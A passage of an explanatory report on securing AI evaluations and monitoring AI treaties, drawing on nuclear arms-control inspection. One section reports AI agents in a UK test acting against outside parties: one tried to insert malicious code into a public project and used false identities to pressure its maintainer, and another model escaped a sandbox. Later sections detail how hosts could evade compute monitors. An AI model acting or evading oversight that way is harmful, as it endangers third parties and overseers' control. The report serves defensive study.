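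TA419 has targeted think tanks, universities, law firms and defence contractors in the US and Japan since at least April 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy*. *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026) reports that Reuters identified one target as Alex Engler, a former White House official who now heads a university technology centre. China has long denied carrying out cyberespionage.

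These reports describe attempts, and none confirms that the group got into an account. They concern experts outside government more than the testing institutes. But a policy expert's mailbox may contain draft rules and correspondence with regulators, which an attacker could use to make the next fake email more convincing. Proofpoint recommends passkeys, a login method that a fake site can't relay because it works only on the genuine site. An institute can require passkeys for its own staff, but it has less control over the academics and consultants who advise it.

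### Failures during testing

An institute that tests dangerous models can also be a source of attacks. In July 2026 AISI gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge, in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of the runs, AI agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. This sequence lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. AISI found no resulting harm.

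AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models, and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July, when data left a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. The alert came from general monitoring because AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself in real time. A human intruder who avoided Tor, which is conspicuous, might have stayed hidden for longer. AISI now plans to monitor evaluations in real time and to require a reason each time it grants internet access.

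One agent also left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Evaluators usually treat each run as a separate measurement, so if a run succeeds with help from an earlier one, the success rate no longer measures how often the model would succeed alone.

About a week later, the American firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's open model, had escaped a test environment and reached the internet. The environment was misconfigured, and the model did not try to break into other websites. Avcioglu (2026), in *Chinese AI model escapes UK government testing sandbox, researchers say*, says that AISI operated the environment, while Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox* says only that AISI developed it. If AISI only developed it, someone else may have misconfigured it.

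Frontier Security blamed the model's lack of guardrails, and *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes a dispute over whether the guardrails or the configuration was at fault. The configuration seems the more important problem for an evaluator, since a test environment is meant to contain models even when they lack guardrails. AISI drew the same lesson from its own incident.

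### Harm without theft

An intruder might gain more by changing a test result than by copying it. For example, altering the records of Claude Mythos Preview's three successes on The Last Ones could have made it appear that no model could finish that range. A competitor might instead want to make a harmless model look dangerous, perhaps delaying its release.

A developer that obtained the secret test questions could train its model to do well on a safety test, or to fail a test of dangerous abilities. The institute's records would then be accurate, but the results would be misleading. This cheating is harder to discover than an altered score, because repeating the test gives the same result, so the institute would need new questions to detect it.

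Repeating a test helps against altered records. Ten new runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, for instance, would cost less than $2,000 on a separate system. But the institute would need access to the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn by then.

An intruder can sometimes cast doubt on a regulator's findings just by showing that a break-in happened. Suppose the AI Office fines a developer over a failed test, and someone later publishes files from the office's servers. The developer could argue that the intruder had changed the result, and the office might struggle to prove otherwise. An intruder could also mix forged documents with genuine ones, forcing the office to reveal more of its files to refute the forgeries.

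A government institute is worth attacking in this way because it is credible. The Decoder notes that critics accused OpenAI and Anthropic of exaggerating the risks when the companies disclosed similar incidents, and that this accusation is harder to make against AISI.

An institute can protect its results in the same way as a developer's logs, by giving the developer a signed fingerprint of the full test records on the day of the test. This can be done without revealing anything about the questions. For important findings, the institute would also need to repeat the test elsewhere, in case an intruder altered the records while the first test was running.

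### Ways of giving evaluators access

How much an intruder can take from an evaluator depends on how the developer provides the model.

| Arrangement | What a break-in at the evaluator could expose | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the weights at the institute | The weights, permanently | Little after it hands over the copy |
| Remote access to the developer's servers | Use of the model until someone cancels the login | The version tested and the length of access, and it can see the questions |
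| Evaluators on the developer's premises | Notes and conclusions, if everything else stays on site | The equipment, entry to the building and much of what evaluators see |

Keeping a copy of the model's weights at the institute gives the evaluator the most independence, because the developer can't watch the tests, switch to a safer version or end access after a bad result. But it also gives attackers another target. If the developer and the institute each have an independent 5% chance of losing the weights in a year, the chance that at least one of them does is nearly 10%. Keeping the copy for only one month would reduce the institute's risk to about 0.4%, unless attackers know when the tests take place and prepare for them.

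Governments may reply that they can guard a copy better than the company. They have staff-vetting powers that private companies lack, and some have isolated networks for secret material. This argument is reasonable when the developer's security is poor, but the developer still has its copies, so even a very safe institute adds some risk. An isolated network also rules out tests that need the internet, like those AISI ran in July.

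With remote access the weights stay with the developer, but an intruder who stole an evaluator's login could collect the model's answers for distillation. The greater danger is that the intruder would use the unfiltered model to attack someone. GPT-6.2 Astra needed about 15 hours on Zero Energy, so a login stolen on Friday evening and cancelled on Monday morning would allow about four attacks of that length in a row, or many more in parallel. Developers can reduce this risk with logins that expire quickly, work only from the institute's own machines and have a spending limit.

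An evaluator who tests a model remotely depends on the developer's honesty. The developer can record the questions, and could in principle recognise the evaluator's account and serve a more cautious model. Remote attestation might eventually show which model gave the answers, but physical attacks on current chips make it weak evidence when the developer owns the servers. The EU AI Act lets the Commission demand access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, so the Commission's AI Office is not limited to the access a developer offers.

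Embedded evaluators, who work on the developer's premises, can see things that remote testers cannot, such as training in progress or whether a door the company described as guarded has a guard. Little sensitive information has to leave the building. But each evaluator becomes another insider whom an intelligence service could bribe or deceive, and the developer can restrict what they see. Evaluators who work with a company's staff every day may also become reluctant to criticise them. A contract can help by guaranteeing access, letting evaluators publish without the company's approval and having someone other than the company pay them.

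The best arrangement probably differs by task. Remote access seems adequate for most tests of a model's abilities. A copy at the institute is easier to justify when the developer has a strong reason to cheat and the institute is at least as secure as the developer. Inspectors should usually check security plans at the developer's offices. Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance per year of having their plan stolen, so on average one plan is stolen every two years. If a regulator also stores copies of all ten and has the same 5% chance of a break-in, the average number stolen doubles, and a single break-in would expose all ten.

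The regulator needs some record, because a developer might later change the plan or claim that inspectors had approved something else. It could keep a fingerprint of the plan and require the developer to produce the original on request, treating a missing original as a violation. But the regulator could not easily compare developers' plans this way, and staff would have to travel to reread one. The AI Office added 38 people for its new enforcement work, according to Financial Express, and a team of that size might well prefer to keep the plans in Brussels.

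## What arms control learned about inspection equipment

Nuclear inspectors have long worked in buildings owned by the party they are checking. They can't open a sealed container to confirm that it holds a warhead, because the design is secret and the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts who may learn it. They need a device that can confirm the warhead is there but reveals almost nothing else about it, and the host will want to supply that device, or at least examine it. Chambers (2020), in *Non Proliferation Nuclear Forensics*, asks how anyone can trust equipment that another party supplied, or data that passed through an insecure network. A regulator who relies on a developer's chips and logs has the same two problems.

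### Who had the device last

Inspection equipment has to pass two checks. In authentication, the inspector confirms that the device reports accurately. In certification, the host confirms that it doesn't leak secrets. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, point out that either check is fairly easy alone, but doing both is difficult because each party wants to be the last to examine the device in private. A host who keeps it overnight after the inspector's check could add a hidden switch that makes it approve a fake, and an inspector who has it last could add a transmitter.

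Countries that host inspectors have good reason to worry that inspection equipment could be used to spy on them. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the monitoring system that United Nations weapons inspectors ran in Iraq.

MacArthur and colleagues propose that the host and inspector design the measuring device together, and that the host then certify several identical copies. The inspector chooses one copy at random for the measurement and takes at least one other home to dismantle. The host knows that every copy is safe to use, and the inspector learns whether the copies match the agreed design.

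Suppose the host makes ten copies and secretly alters two. The inspector uses one and dismantles three others. The host gets away with cheating only if the inspector uses an altered copy and dismantles three sound ones, which has a probability of

2/10 × (8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7) ≈ 13%.

The host's odds are worse if it alters more copies or only one. But the calculation assumes that the inspector's experts would recognise an alteration. Random selection doesn't help if all ten copies contain a flaw that nobody can find.

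The chosen copy must also stay untouched in the host's building until the measurement, so the inspector relies on seals or guards. MacArthur and colleagues warn that the method can become cumbersome and expensive, and that how it would work in practice is poorly understood. They also assume that both parties want the treaty to succeed. A host may behave better if it will soon inspect the other side in return, but this gives little protection when only one side has anything to inspect.

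### How an information barrier works

An information barrier measures something secret and shows the inspector only a yes or no. To check a plutonium warhead, the host places its sealed container next to a detector. Plutonium emits gamma rays with characteristic energies, and the detector turns each ray into an electrical pulse whose size depends on the ray's energy. The electronics count the pulses of each size, and the resulting spectrum shows which isotopes of plutonium are present and in what proportions.

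The exact proportions may be secret, so the inspector never sees the spectrum. Software inside the barrier calculates the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240, compares it with a threshold both parties have agreed on, turns on a green or red light, and then erases the data. The box must also block radio signals, sounds and anything else that might carry the data out, and must not reveal secrets if it breaks down.

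An inspection device that shows its result with a single light can still leak a secret if the inspector chooses what it tests. An inspector who could set a new threshold for each measurement could halve the range of possible ratios each time, and ten measurements would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. The parties therefore have to fix the threshold in advance and limit what the inspector can measure.

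The barrier that protects the host's secrets also hides any evidence of cheating. An inspector who sees a green light can't tell whether the software found plutonium or a hidden switch turned the light on.

### The UK–Norway Initiative

In 2007 Britain and Norway began to build an information barrier, in the first such collaboration between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes two prototypes, one made in each country from the same design. Both used ordinary commercial components in separate modules. Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to replace any module with a spare, then take the original away and examine it. After a measurement, the inspector could still examine every module except the one that had processed the secret data.

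The two countries tested the prototypes in Norway in June 2009, in an exercise that simulated dismantling an imaginary bomb called Odin. They swapped roles, so Norway played the nuclear power and British experts played the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium. The barrier worked all four times the inspectors used it, and they reported high confidence that they had followed the bomb through its dismantling.

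That result is little evidence of how the barrier would perform against someone trying to cheat. The host supplied all the equipment used in the secure area, and the participants only pretended to authenticate it. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found vehicles almost impossible to seal to their satisfaction. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts, which let some of them take measurements unsupervised. The two sides also became friendlier as the work went on. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) warns that a party may mistake its trust in the other side for confidence in the process.

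A second exercise, at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in 2010, had stricter security. The host again insisted on supplying and operating the equipment, but agreed to random selection and confirmatory inspection, according to the UK Government (2012). The inspectors were not allowed to know how the weapon's container was built, so they couldn't judge how a host might fool the detector or get past a seal, and they left without a workable inspection plan.

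In 2012 the team tested the barrier on hundreds of grams of plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, and then made its calculations more accurate. They also wrote the same analysis in two programming languages to find out which was easier to authenticate. Ada is easier to read, but the inspector also has to trust the compiler, the program that translates it into processor instructions. Assembly code is harder to read but already close to those instructions. In 2015 Norway and the United Kingdom still called the barrier a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection.

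Even a perfect barrier would not have solved what specialists call the initialization problem. The UK-Norway Initiative's workshop report (2012) describes this as finding out whether what the host calls a warhead in a box "is really a warhead in a box". A green light shows that the box contains the right kind of plutonium, but the host could have put in a lump of it and kept the warhead. In 2009 the inspectors asked for documents on the bomb's history. These helped, but they also came from the host.

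### A processor from the 1970s

Most information barriers have used electronics far more complicated than their task requires. One American design ran a version of Windows XP. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) argues that after thirty years of research nobody had demonstrated a viable system, mainly because neither side could trust the electronics.

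One warhead inspection device was built around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, while modern processors have billions. The computer is too limited for anyone to hide much extra software on it. The processor's designers are also very unlikely to have planted a flaw that would defeat a kind of warhead inspection nobody had yet imagined. Hobbyists have photographed the processor's circuits and rebuilt it transistor by transistor, so specialists may understand it better than any other processor.

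The device compares an object's gamma spectrum with a template, a stored spectrum from an object that the inspector already accepts as genuine. It sorts the gamma rays into 12 ranges of energy. If the template has Tᵢ counts in range i and the new measurement has Mᵢ, the computer calculates

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ,

adding up all 12 ranges. If a range should have 20,000 counts and has 20,200, it adds 2 to the total, which is well within normal variation. If it has 21,000, it adds 50. Kütt and Glaser set the limit for a match at 100, though the parties to a real treaty would have to negotiate it.

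Researchers took 150 measurements of a cobalt source and 150 of the same source with a little caesium added, and the scores clearly separated the two. Each measurement would take two to three minutes at the radiation levels they expect in an inspection. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes, short enough for a person to check line by line.

The experiment shows that the task needs very little computing power. But it used small laboratory sources instead of warheads, and the researchers had yet to check that the physical chip matched the known design. Manufacturers still make the 6502, so a host could have a new one made with extra circuits. Current manufacturing methods could fit more than a billion transistors into the area of the original chip. Kütt and Glaser plan either to compare chips with the original circuit under X-ray microscopes or to prove the age of the components. The inspector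 also has to trust the prototype's other parts, including a modern power supply for the detector.

Simple equipment is feasible to check, but someone still has to check it. Comparing 4,237 transistors with a diagram is manageable, unlike checking the billions in an AI chip.

### Comparing warheads without recording the secret

An information barrier collects the secret and is designed to contain it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) propose never recording the secret in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*. Their method borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

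The host sends a beam of neutrons through a warhead towards a grid of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts form a picture of the inside, like an X-ray. To hide the picture, the host secretly preloads each detector with the difference between an agreed total and the count a genuine warhead would produce. This example uses four detectors and an agreed total of 1,000.

| Detector | Secret preload | Added by a genuine warhead | Final count | Added by a fake | Final count |
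|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 550 | 1,150 |
| 3 | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 450 | 1,150 |
| 4 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 |

A genuine warhead gives the same final count everywhere, so the inspector sees a flat image with no information about the design. The fake has less material in the middle, so more neutrons get through there. In practice, counts vary randomly, typically by about √1,000, or 32. An excess of 150 is nearly five times that, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The preloads have to vary randomly too, or the inspector could use the size of the variation in the final counts to work out how many of them came from the warhead.

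A dishonest host could preload the detectors so that a fake warhead passes inspection. To prevent this, the host has to present a trusted reference warhead and the item under test, along with two preloaded sets of detectors. The inspector decides at the last moment which set to use on which object. If the host has prepared one set for the real warhead and one for a fake, the inspector has a 50% chance of using each set on the wrong object and exposing the fraud. After five rounds with new sets, a cheat would escape detection only about 3% of the time. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence at that point as 95%.

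In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston described an earlier version of the idea, in which two sets of detectors start with the same random numbers and their counters return to zero when full. For example, a counter with eight positions that starts at 5 and receives 4 counts ends at 1. After the measurement, each set still looks random, but the two sets match if the objects do. This version would need detectors that can discard the overflow, whereas adding up to a fixed total can work without electronics.

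Philippe, Goldston and colleagues demonstrated such a system in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). Their detectors contain tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so there is no software to hide a switch in. Because the final counts contain no secret if all goes well, the inspector can examine the detectors afterwards. The inspector no longer has to trust a processor, but both sides have to trust that the neutron source is steady and that the bubbles behave as expected. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* quotes Glaser as asking whether anyone could tell a preloaded bubble from a fresh one. An inspector who could tell them apart could subtract the preload and recover the picture.

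Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review from Sandia National Laboratories, found other ways the secret could leak. If the neutron source fails to start, the detectors show only the preload, and the inspector can subtract it from 1,000 to get the image of the warhead. If the warhead is slightly out of position, the edges of its parts appear in the image. Small errors could also add up over many inspections. Even an honest host therefore risks revealing its secrets whenever the equipment fails.

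Marleau and colleagues also saw no way to do without a trusted reference warhead. Without one, the method shows only that the objects are the same, and they could all be empty containers. An inspector could pick a reference from a deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to put fakes on its own missiles, but would then have to ensure that nobody swapped it between inspections. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, published in 2023, still describes the search for a satisfactory protocol as unfinished.

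### Seals, cameras and signed data

Random selection and reference warheads both depend on seals, which have a poor record. In the 1990s a team led by Roger Johnston at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested 94 kinds of seal, many of them in use for important purposes, and defeated every one with quick, cheap, low-tech methods. Expensive seals were not reliably harder to defeat. But the team thought small changes to many of the seals, or to how people used them, would make them much better.

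A good seal has a feature that even its maker can't copy. In the 2009 exercise, the inspectors mixed glitter into glue on seals that the host had supplied. They photographed the random pattern and later switched between old and new photographs to see whether anything had moved. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, records unique marks inside its metal seals and checks them against that record when the seals are returned. It also uses electronic seals that send light through a loop of optical fibre and log the time of any break.

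IAEA cameras record places such as fuel stores between inspectors' visits. They sign their images digitally, and some send data to the agency remotely. To replace an hour of video, a host country would have to extract the signing key or tamper with the camera before it signs the images. Switching the camera off is much easier, and signatures can't prevent it. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 IAEA cameras, and the agency could not reconstruct what they would have recorded.

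The stations that monitor for nuclear tests measure tremors, underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles. They digitally sign the data before sending it to Vienna, and member states can receive it and check the signatures themselves. The host country can read the data too, so it can confirm that the station sends nothing else.

However, a device can hide information in the signature itself, because some schemes allow many valid signatures for the same message and the device can choose among them. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, discovered this problem while studying proposals for monitoring missile silos. Ten hidden bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,024. The simplest form of RSA avoids this problem because each message has only one valid signature.

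In August 2019, after an explosion at a Russian missile test site, several Russian stations that monitor radioactive particles stopped sending data to the international network that detects nuclear tests. A host country can cut off data from its own stations, but a large underground explosion shakes the ground far beyond its borders, where stations in other countries can detect it. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, even though North Korea hosts no station.

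### Attacks on inspectorates

The organisations that run inspections are targets too. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers next to the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with equipment in their hired car for breaking into its wireless network. The organisation was then working on the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England and a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The officers had also planned to travel to Switzerland, where a laboratory in Spiez analyses samples for the organisation. Russia denied that they were there to hack anyone.

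Dutch counterintelligence stopped this operation with British help. The organisation might not have noticed it alone, and few inspectorates have their own intelligence service. An AI inspectorate would probably also depend on its host country for this kind of protection, which may worry members who distrust that country.

In 2012, hackers published the contact details of more than 100 nuclear experts, taken from an old IAEA server that the agency said it had already shut down. Neither case shows that anyone changed an inspection result. But a state that can read an inspectorate's email may learn where inspectors will go next and remove evidence before they arrive. Good seals and information barriers do not protect against this.

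### Why chips are harder than warheads

Some of these methods suit AI inspection well. Joint design and random selection could help with any equipment that both parties must trust. Signing data near the sensor and letting the host read it also makes sense. Some problems are easier with computers. An inspector can't easily bring kilograms of plutonium to test a detector, but can bring any program to test a chip. Marleau and colleagues expected each warhead measurement to take tens of minutes to hours, so few repetitions would be practical. A computer can repeat a simple digital challenge many times in seconds, and after 20 rounds with a 50% chance of detection each, a cheat would have about a one in a million chance of escaping detection. More complicated claims take much longer. In 2015 the same review put the time for a zero-knowledge proof about a single digital fingerprint at hours or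 days, and a training run involves far more computation.

Scale is a bigger obstacle. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* puts the American and Russian arsenals at about 13,000 weapons in total. If each weapon took an hour to inspect, the work would take 6.5 person-years, assuming 2,000 working hours a year. Inspecting 20 million AI chips at the same rate would take 10,000 person-years. Inspectors would have to check a sample of the chips instead, which could miss a small hidden cluster.

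A warhead has one purpose, but the same chip can run weather forecasts or train a forbidden model. Britain and Norway spent years on a device that checks a single property of plutonium, a property that doesn't change when someone installs new software. A similar device for AI would have to classify workloads that developers keep changing, under rules that regulators may also change.

Software updates undermine the checks. Once both parties have approved an information barrier, they can lock it away and keep it unchanged for years. An AI server needs security fixes, sometimes within hours, and each fix changes software that the parties have already examined. If approving a fix takes a month, the host must either run vulnerable servers until then or install software that the inspector hasn't checked. The inspector might prefer the delay, but it would also help a thief trying to steal the host's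 weights.

The most basic difference between plutonium and computation is that plutonium has mass and emits radiation, so inspectors can weigh it, count it and notice when some is missing. Computation has no mass, and copying a model removes nothing. A training run uses electricity, but so does permitted work. Unlike a nuclear test, a training run causes no tremors that other countries can detect.

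Arms control treaties have often avoided a similar difficulty by checking something easier. American and Russian agreements mainly counted missiles and bombers instead of warheads, partly because nobody had a good way to verify warheads without revealing their design. The closest equivalent for AI is to count chips and limit how they are connected, so that inspectors rely less on the chips' own reports. Small, single-purpose devices outside the chips could then do some of the remaining monitoring, and they would be much easier to keep simple than the chips.

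## Monitoring an AI treaty with devices, data and people

Counting the chips in a data centre doesn't show how they have been used. Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors could check this under a treaty. Each country would declare its large computing clusters and what it used them for. Inspectors would then check that the country had used the declared computing as stated and had no undeclared large-scale computing. "Large-scale" here means thousands of high-end chips running for several months, so these checks could miss someone using a hundred chips to run a stolen model.

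A host could cheat in four ways. It could lie about a declared training run, describe the run honestly and hope nobody notices that it broke a rule, run secret work in a declared data centre, or build a data centre that inspectors don't know about. A host will probably choose whichever is easiest to hide, so the treaty is only about as strong as its weakest check. If the host hides a little in several places, each check may miss it, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check below the treaty's overall limit.

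The declarations would include model weights, code, training data and users' prompts, so computers that both sides trust would have to check them and report little more than a pass or fail.

### Six layers

Baker and colleagues sort the possible methods of monitoring a treaty into six layers. They think each layer, if fully built, could check compliance with the whole treaty on its own.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main difficulty |
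|---|---|---|
| Chip features | Signed reports from the AI chips | The owner can attack the chips, and the inspector may not trust their maker |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The fastest links are very hard to tap |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signals, combined with re-running declared work | Different work can use the same amount of power |
| Whistleblowers | Staff who choose to report a violation | It depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
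| Interviews | Staff who reveal a violation under questioning | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spying by other countries | Third countries can't easily check the findings |

The chip features rely on remote attestation, which researchers have forged on current servers with cheap equipment. Network taps and analog sensors are separate from the chips, so engineers can design them for security instead of speed and add some versions to existing data centres.

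### Network taps

A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. Baker and colleagues sketch a version in which taps record random samples of everything entering and leaving each chip or server, including kernels, the small programs that tell a chip which calculations to do. The taps can't keep everything, because at 100 GB per second a tap would fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds.

The samples then go to secured computers for comparison with the host's declaration. The inspector re-runs some of the recorded kernels to confirm that the chip's instructions mean what the host says. The inspector must then show that the cluster ran the declared program and nothing else. To do this, the inspector could predict from the declared program which kernels and data should appear, or try to reconstruct the program from the recordings. Baker and colleagues call this an unsolved problem. If the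 chips encrypt what they send each other, the host has to share the keys with the secured computers or turn the encryption off, which could make the host's model weights easier to steal.

Taps on individual chips would reveal the most, but they would have to handle terabytes of data per second on proprietary links or memory connections packaged with the chip. Taps between servers are much easier to build, but they can't record work that stays inside one server.

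*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the cables between the data centre and the outside world. A gateway device computes fingerprints of the data going in and out and sends only the fingerprints to the inspector, while the host stores the data. The inspector later picks fingerprints at random, and the host must deliver the matching data to a secure facility, which checks that the declared work produces it. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰).

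Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A passive optical splitter gives the host a copy of everything sent to the inspector, so the host can confirm that only fingerprints are sent. The device also overwrites the parts of each data packet where the host could hide a message, and sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry a message either. When these steps require random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

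The gateway makes it hard to take a secretly trained model out of the building, though it doesn't prevent the training itself. The largest remaining gap is in the answers the data centre sends its customers. Rounding differences in the hardware can make the same model answer the same prompt slightly differently, and a host can hide data in any variation that the inspector has to tolerate. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this variation could carry 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 GPUs each writing 2,000 tokens per second, that comes to 40 million bits per second, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in less than three days. Software that makes a model's calculations exactly repeatable would close much of the gap, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published some.

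So far the gateway exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

### Re-running work in a trusted cluster

An inspector can test a claimed training run by repeating parts of it. The host keeps the checkpoints saved during training, and the inspector picks two neighbouring ones at random. The inspector then trains the model from the first checkpoint on the declared data and compares the result with the second. If the host was honest, the two should almost match.

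As with broken seals, a random sample is likely to catch widespread cheating but may miss a single fake. For example, a host could join two different training runs and present them as one, so that only the segment at the join would be wrong. If the run has 1,000 segments between checkpoints and the inspector repeats 30 of them, using 3% of the original compute, the chance of picking the wrong segment is 3%. Catching this requires a test that uses less compute and is run on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

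Even a perfect match doesn't prove that the host trained the model as it claims. The declared "training" code could replace the weights with numbers hidden in the data, and it would do the same when the inspector ran it. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the code has the structure of ordinary training and that each checkpoint has memorised the data it saw most recently. The host could also be required to start from random weights and use the data in a random order, which would defeat attacks that need the data carefully arranged. That order can't be fixed in advance when a model generates its own data as it trains, as in some reinforcement learning. Researchers have tested only some of these defences, and in limited experiments.

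The tests would be re-run in a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that each side secures against the other. The inspector supplies and guards the machines so the host can't rig the test. The host can control what leaves the room by searching staff on their way out, blocking radio signals and letting through only a short result, much as a nuclear information barrier shows only a red or green light.

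To reproduce the host's results closely, the inspector may need the same kind of chip, but then any backdoor built in by the manufacturer would also be in the trusted cluster. The inspector could instead ask the host to convert its program to run on other chips, and compare the results. The inspector could also imitate the host's chips in software, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this costs about 10,000 times as much, so it would be practical only for tiny samples.

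### What power readings can show

Re-running the declared work can confirm that it took place, but not that the host did nothing else. Analog sensors are meant to detect any other work by measuring power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals from outside the chips.

The simplest method uses electricity meters to count how many hours the chips were active. The section on compute reporting described a 70-day run on 16,000 chips, which took about 27 million chip-hours and 3.6×10²⁵ operations. If the inspector thinks a good engineer could reach 50% utilisation, the run should have needed only 20 million chip-hours, which leaves 7 million unexplained. The host may have run something secret, or its engineers may have reached only 37% utilisation. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help honest hosts run their programs more efficiently, which would reduce such false alarms.

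A second method uses the total energy. Suppose the host declares D operations, and an honest run could use anything from r₁ to r₂ joules for each. Energy for cooling and idle equipment can vary by E joules, and a hidden operation costs at least r₃. The inspector has to accept any total that an honest run could produce, so the energy reading allows up to

((r₂ − r₁) × D + E) / r₃

hidden operations. For example, let the host declare 10²⁴ operations, which could honestly cost between 1 and 1.3 trillionths of a joule each, and ignore E. A host that runs them as cheaply as possible has 3×10¹¹ joules left over. If hidden operations cost half a trillionth of a joule, it can fit in 6×10²³ of them, 60% as many as it declared.

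The hidden work also needs free time on the chips. If the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and takes half the time, the host can use the other half for 8-bit operations, which run twice as fast. The host can then do as many hidden operations as the chips could do in the whole period with 16-bit numbers.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much hidden work power readings could miss on NVIDIA A100 chips. In the worst case, the readings couldn't exclude hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity for declared work. This figure combines extremes that a real host might not reach together, but an actual schedule designed to avoid detection could hide at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% when the inspector could re-run the declared work under matching conditions and impose the strictest rules in the study.

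If these fractions held for the 16,000 chips above, a host could hide about 3×10²⁵ operations in a year under the strictest rules (5.9%), three times the EU threshold. At 41%, it could hide 2×10²⁶, twice California's threshold. All of these figures also assume that the declared work took place, so the power method depends on re-running that work.

### Recognising training from its electrical signal

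Rapid changes in a chip's power use can reveal what kind of work it is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded these changes in an NVIDIA H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Their software distinguished training from answering prompts and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were new to it. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) instead used the chip's own readings, which a dishonest owner could falsify.

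Both systems performed worse against some disguises. Detection of a diluted form of low-rank adaptation, a kind of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, fell to between 48% and 88% with Gargiulo and Kulp's system and to 43% with Rahman and Tajdari's. Gargiulo and Kulp raised their detection rate back to at least 98% by adding a second test that checks for each update to the model's weights.

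Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs no examples of cheating. He clamped a current sensor to the power cable of one H200 GPU and recorded only permitted work (answering prompts and sitting idle). Software then flagged any five-second period that looked different. It detected at least 99.9% of the periods containing training under each of the five disguises he tried. When he hid 188 short bursts of training among ordinary answers, it detected all of them, typically within three seconds.

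The system's weak point is the recording of permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the host's own chips. When Kimpson added 18 periods of training to the 340 periods used to set the alarm level, the system missed every period of the best-disguised run. It gave no sign of failing and still detected undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it only with undisguised training would have thought it was working. Inspectors would have to control the host's chips while making the recording, and later test the system with disguised training as well.

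The test used one GPU and a very small model, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector. False alarms could also be a problem at scale. Kimpson's system raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held across 16,000 GPUs, there would be over 40,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could perhaps investigate only alarms that persist or affect many chips at once, but a host might then run its secret training in short bursts on a few chips at a time.

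### How independent the layers are

Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", and much of the system's strength depends on this. If each layer had a 30% chance of missing a violation and the layers failed independently, all six would miss it only 0.07% of the time (0.3⁶).

Now add a 10% chance that one compromise blinds the three technical layers. The chance of missing the violation becomes

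0.9 × 0.3⁶ + 0.1 × 0.3³ ≈ 0.34%.

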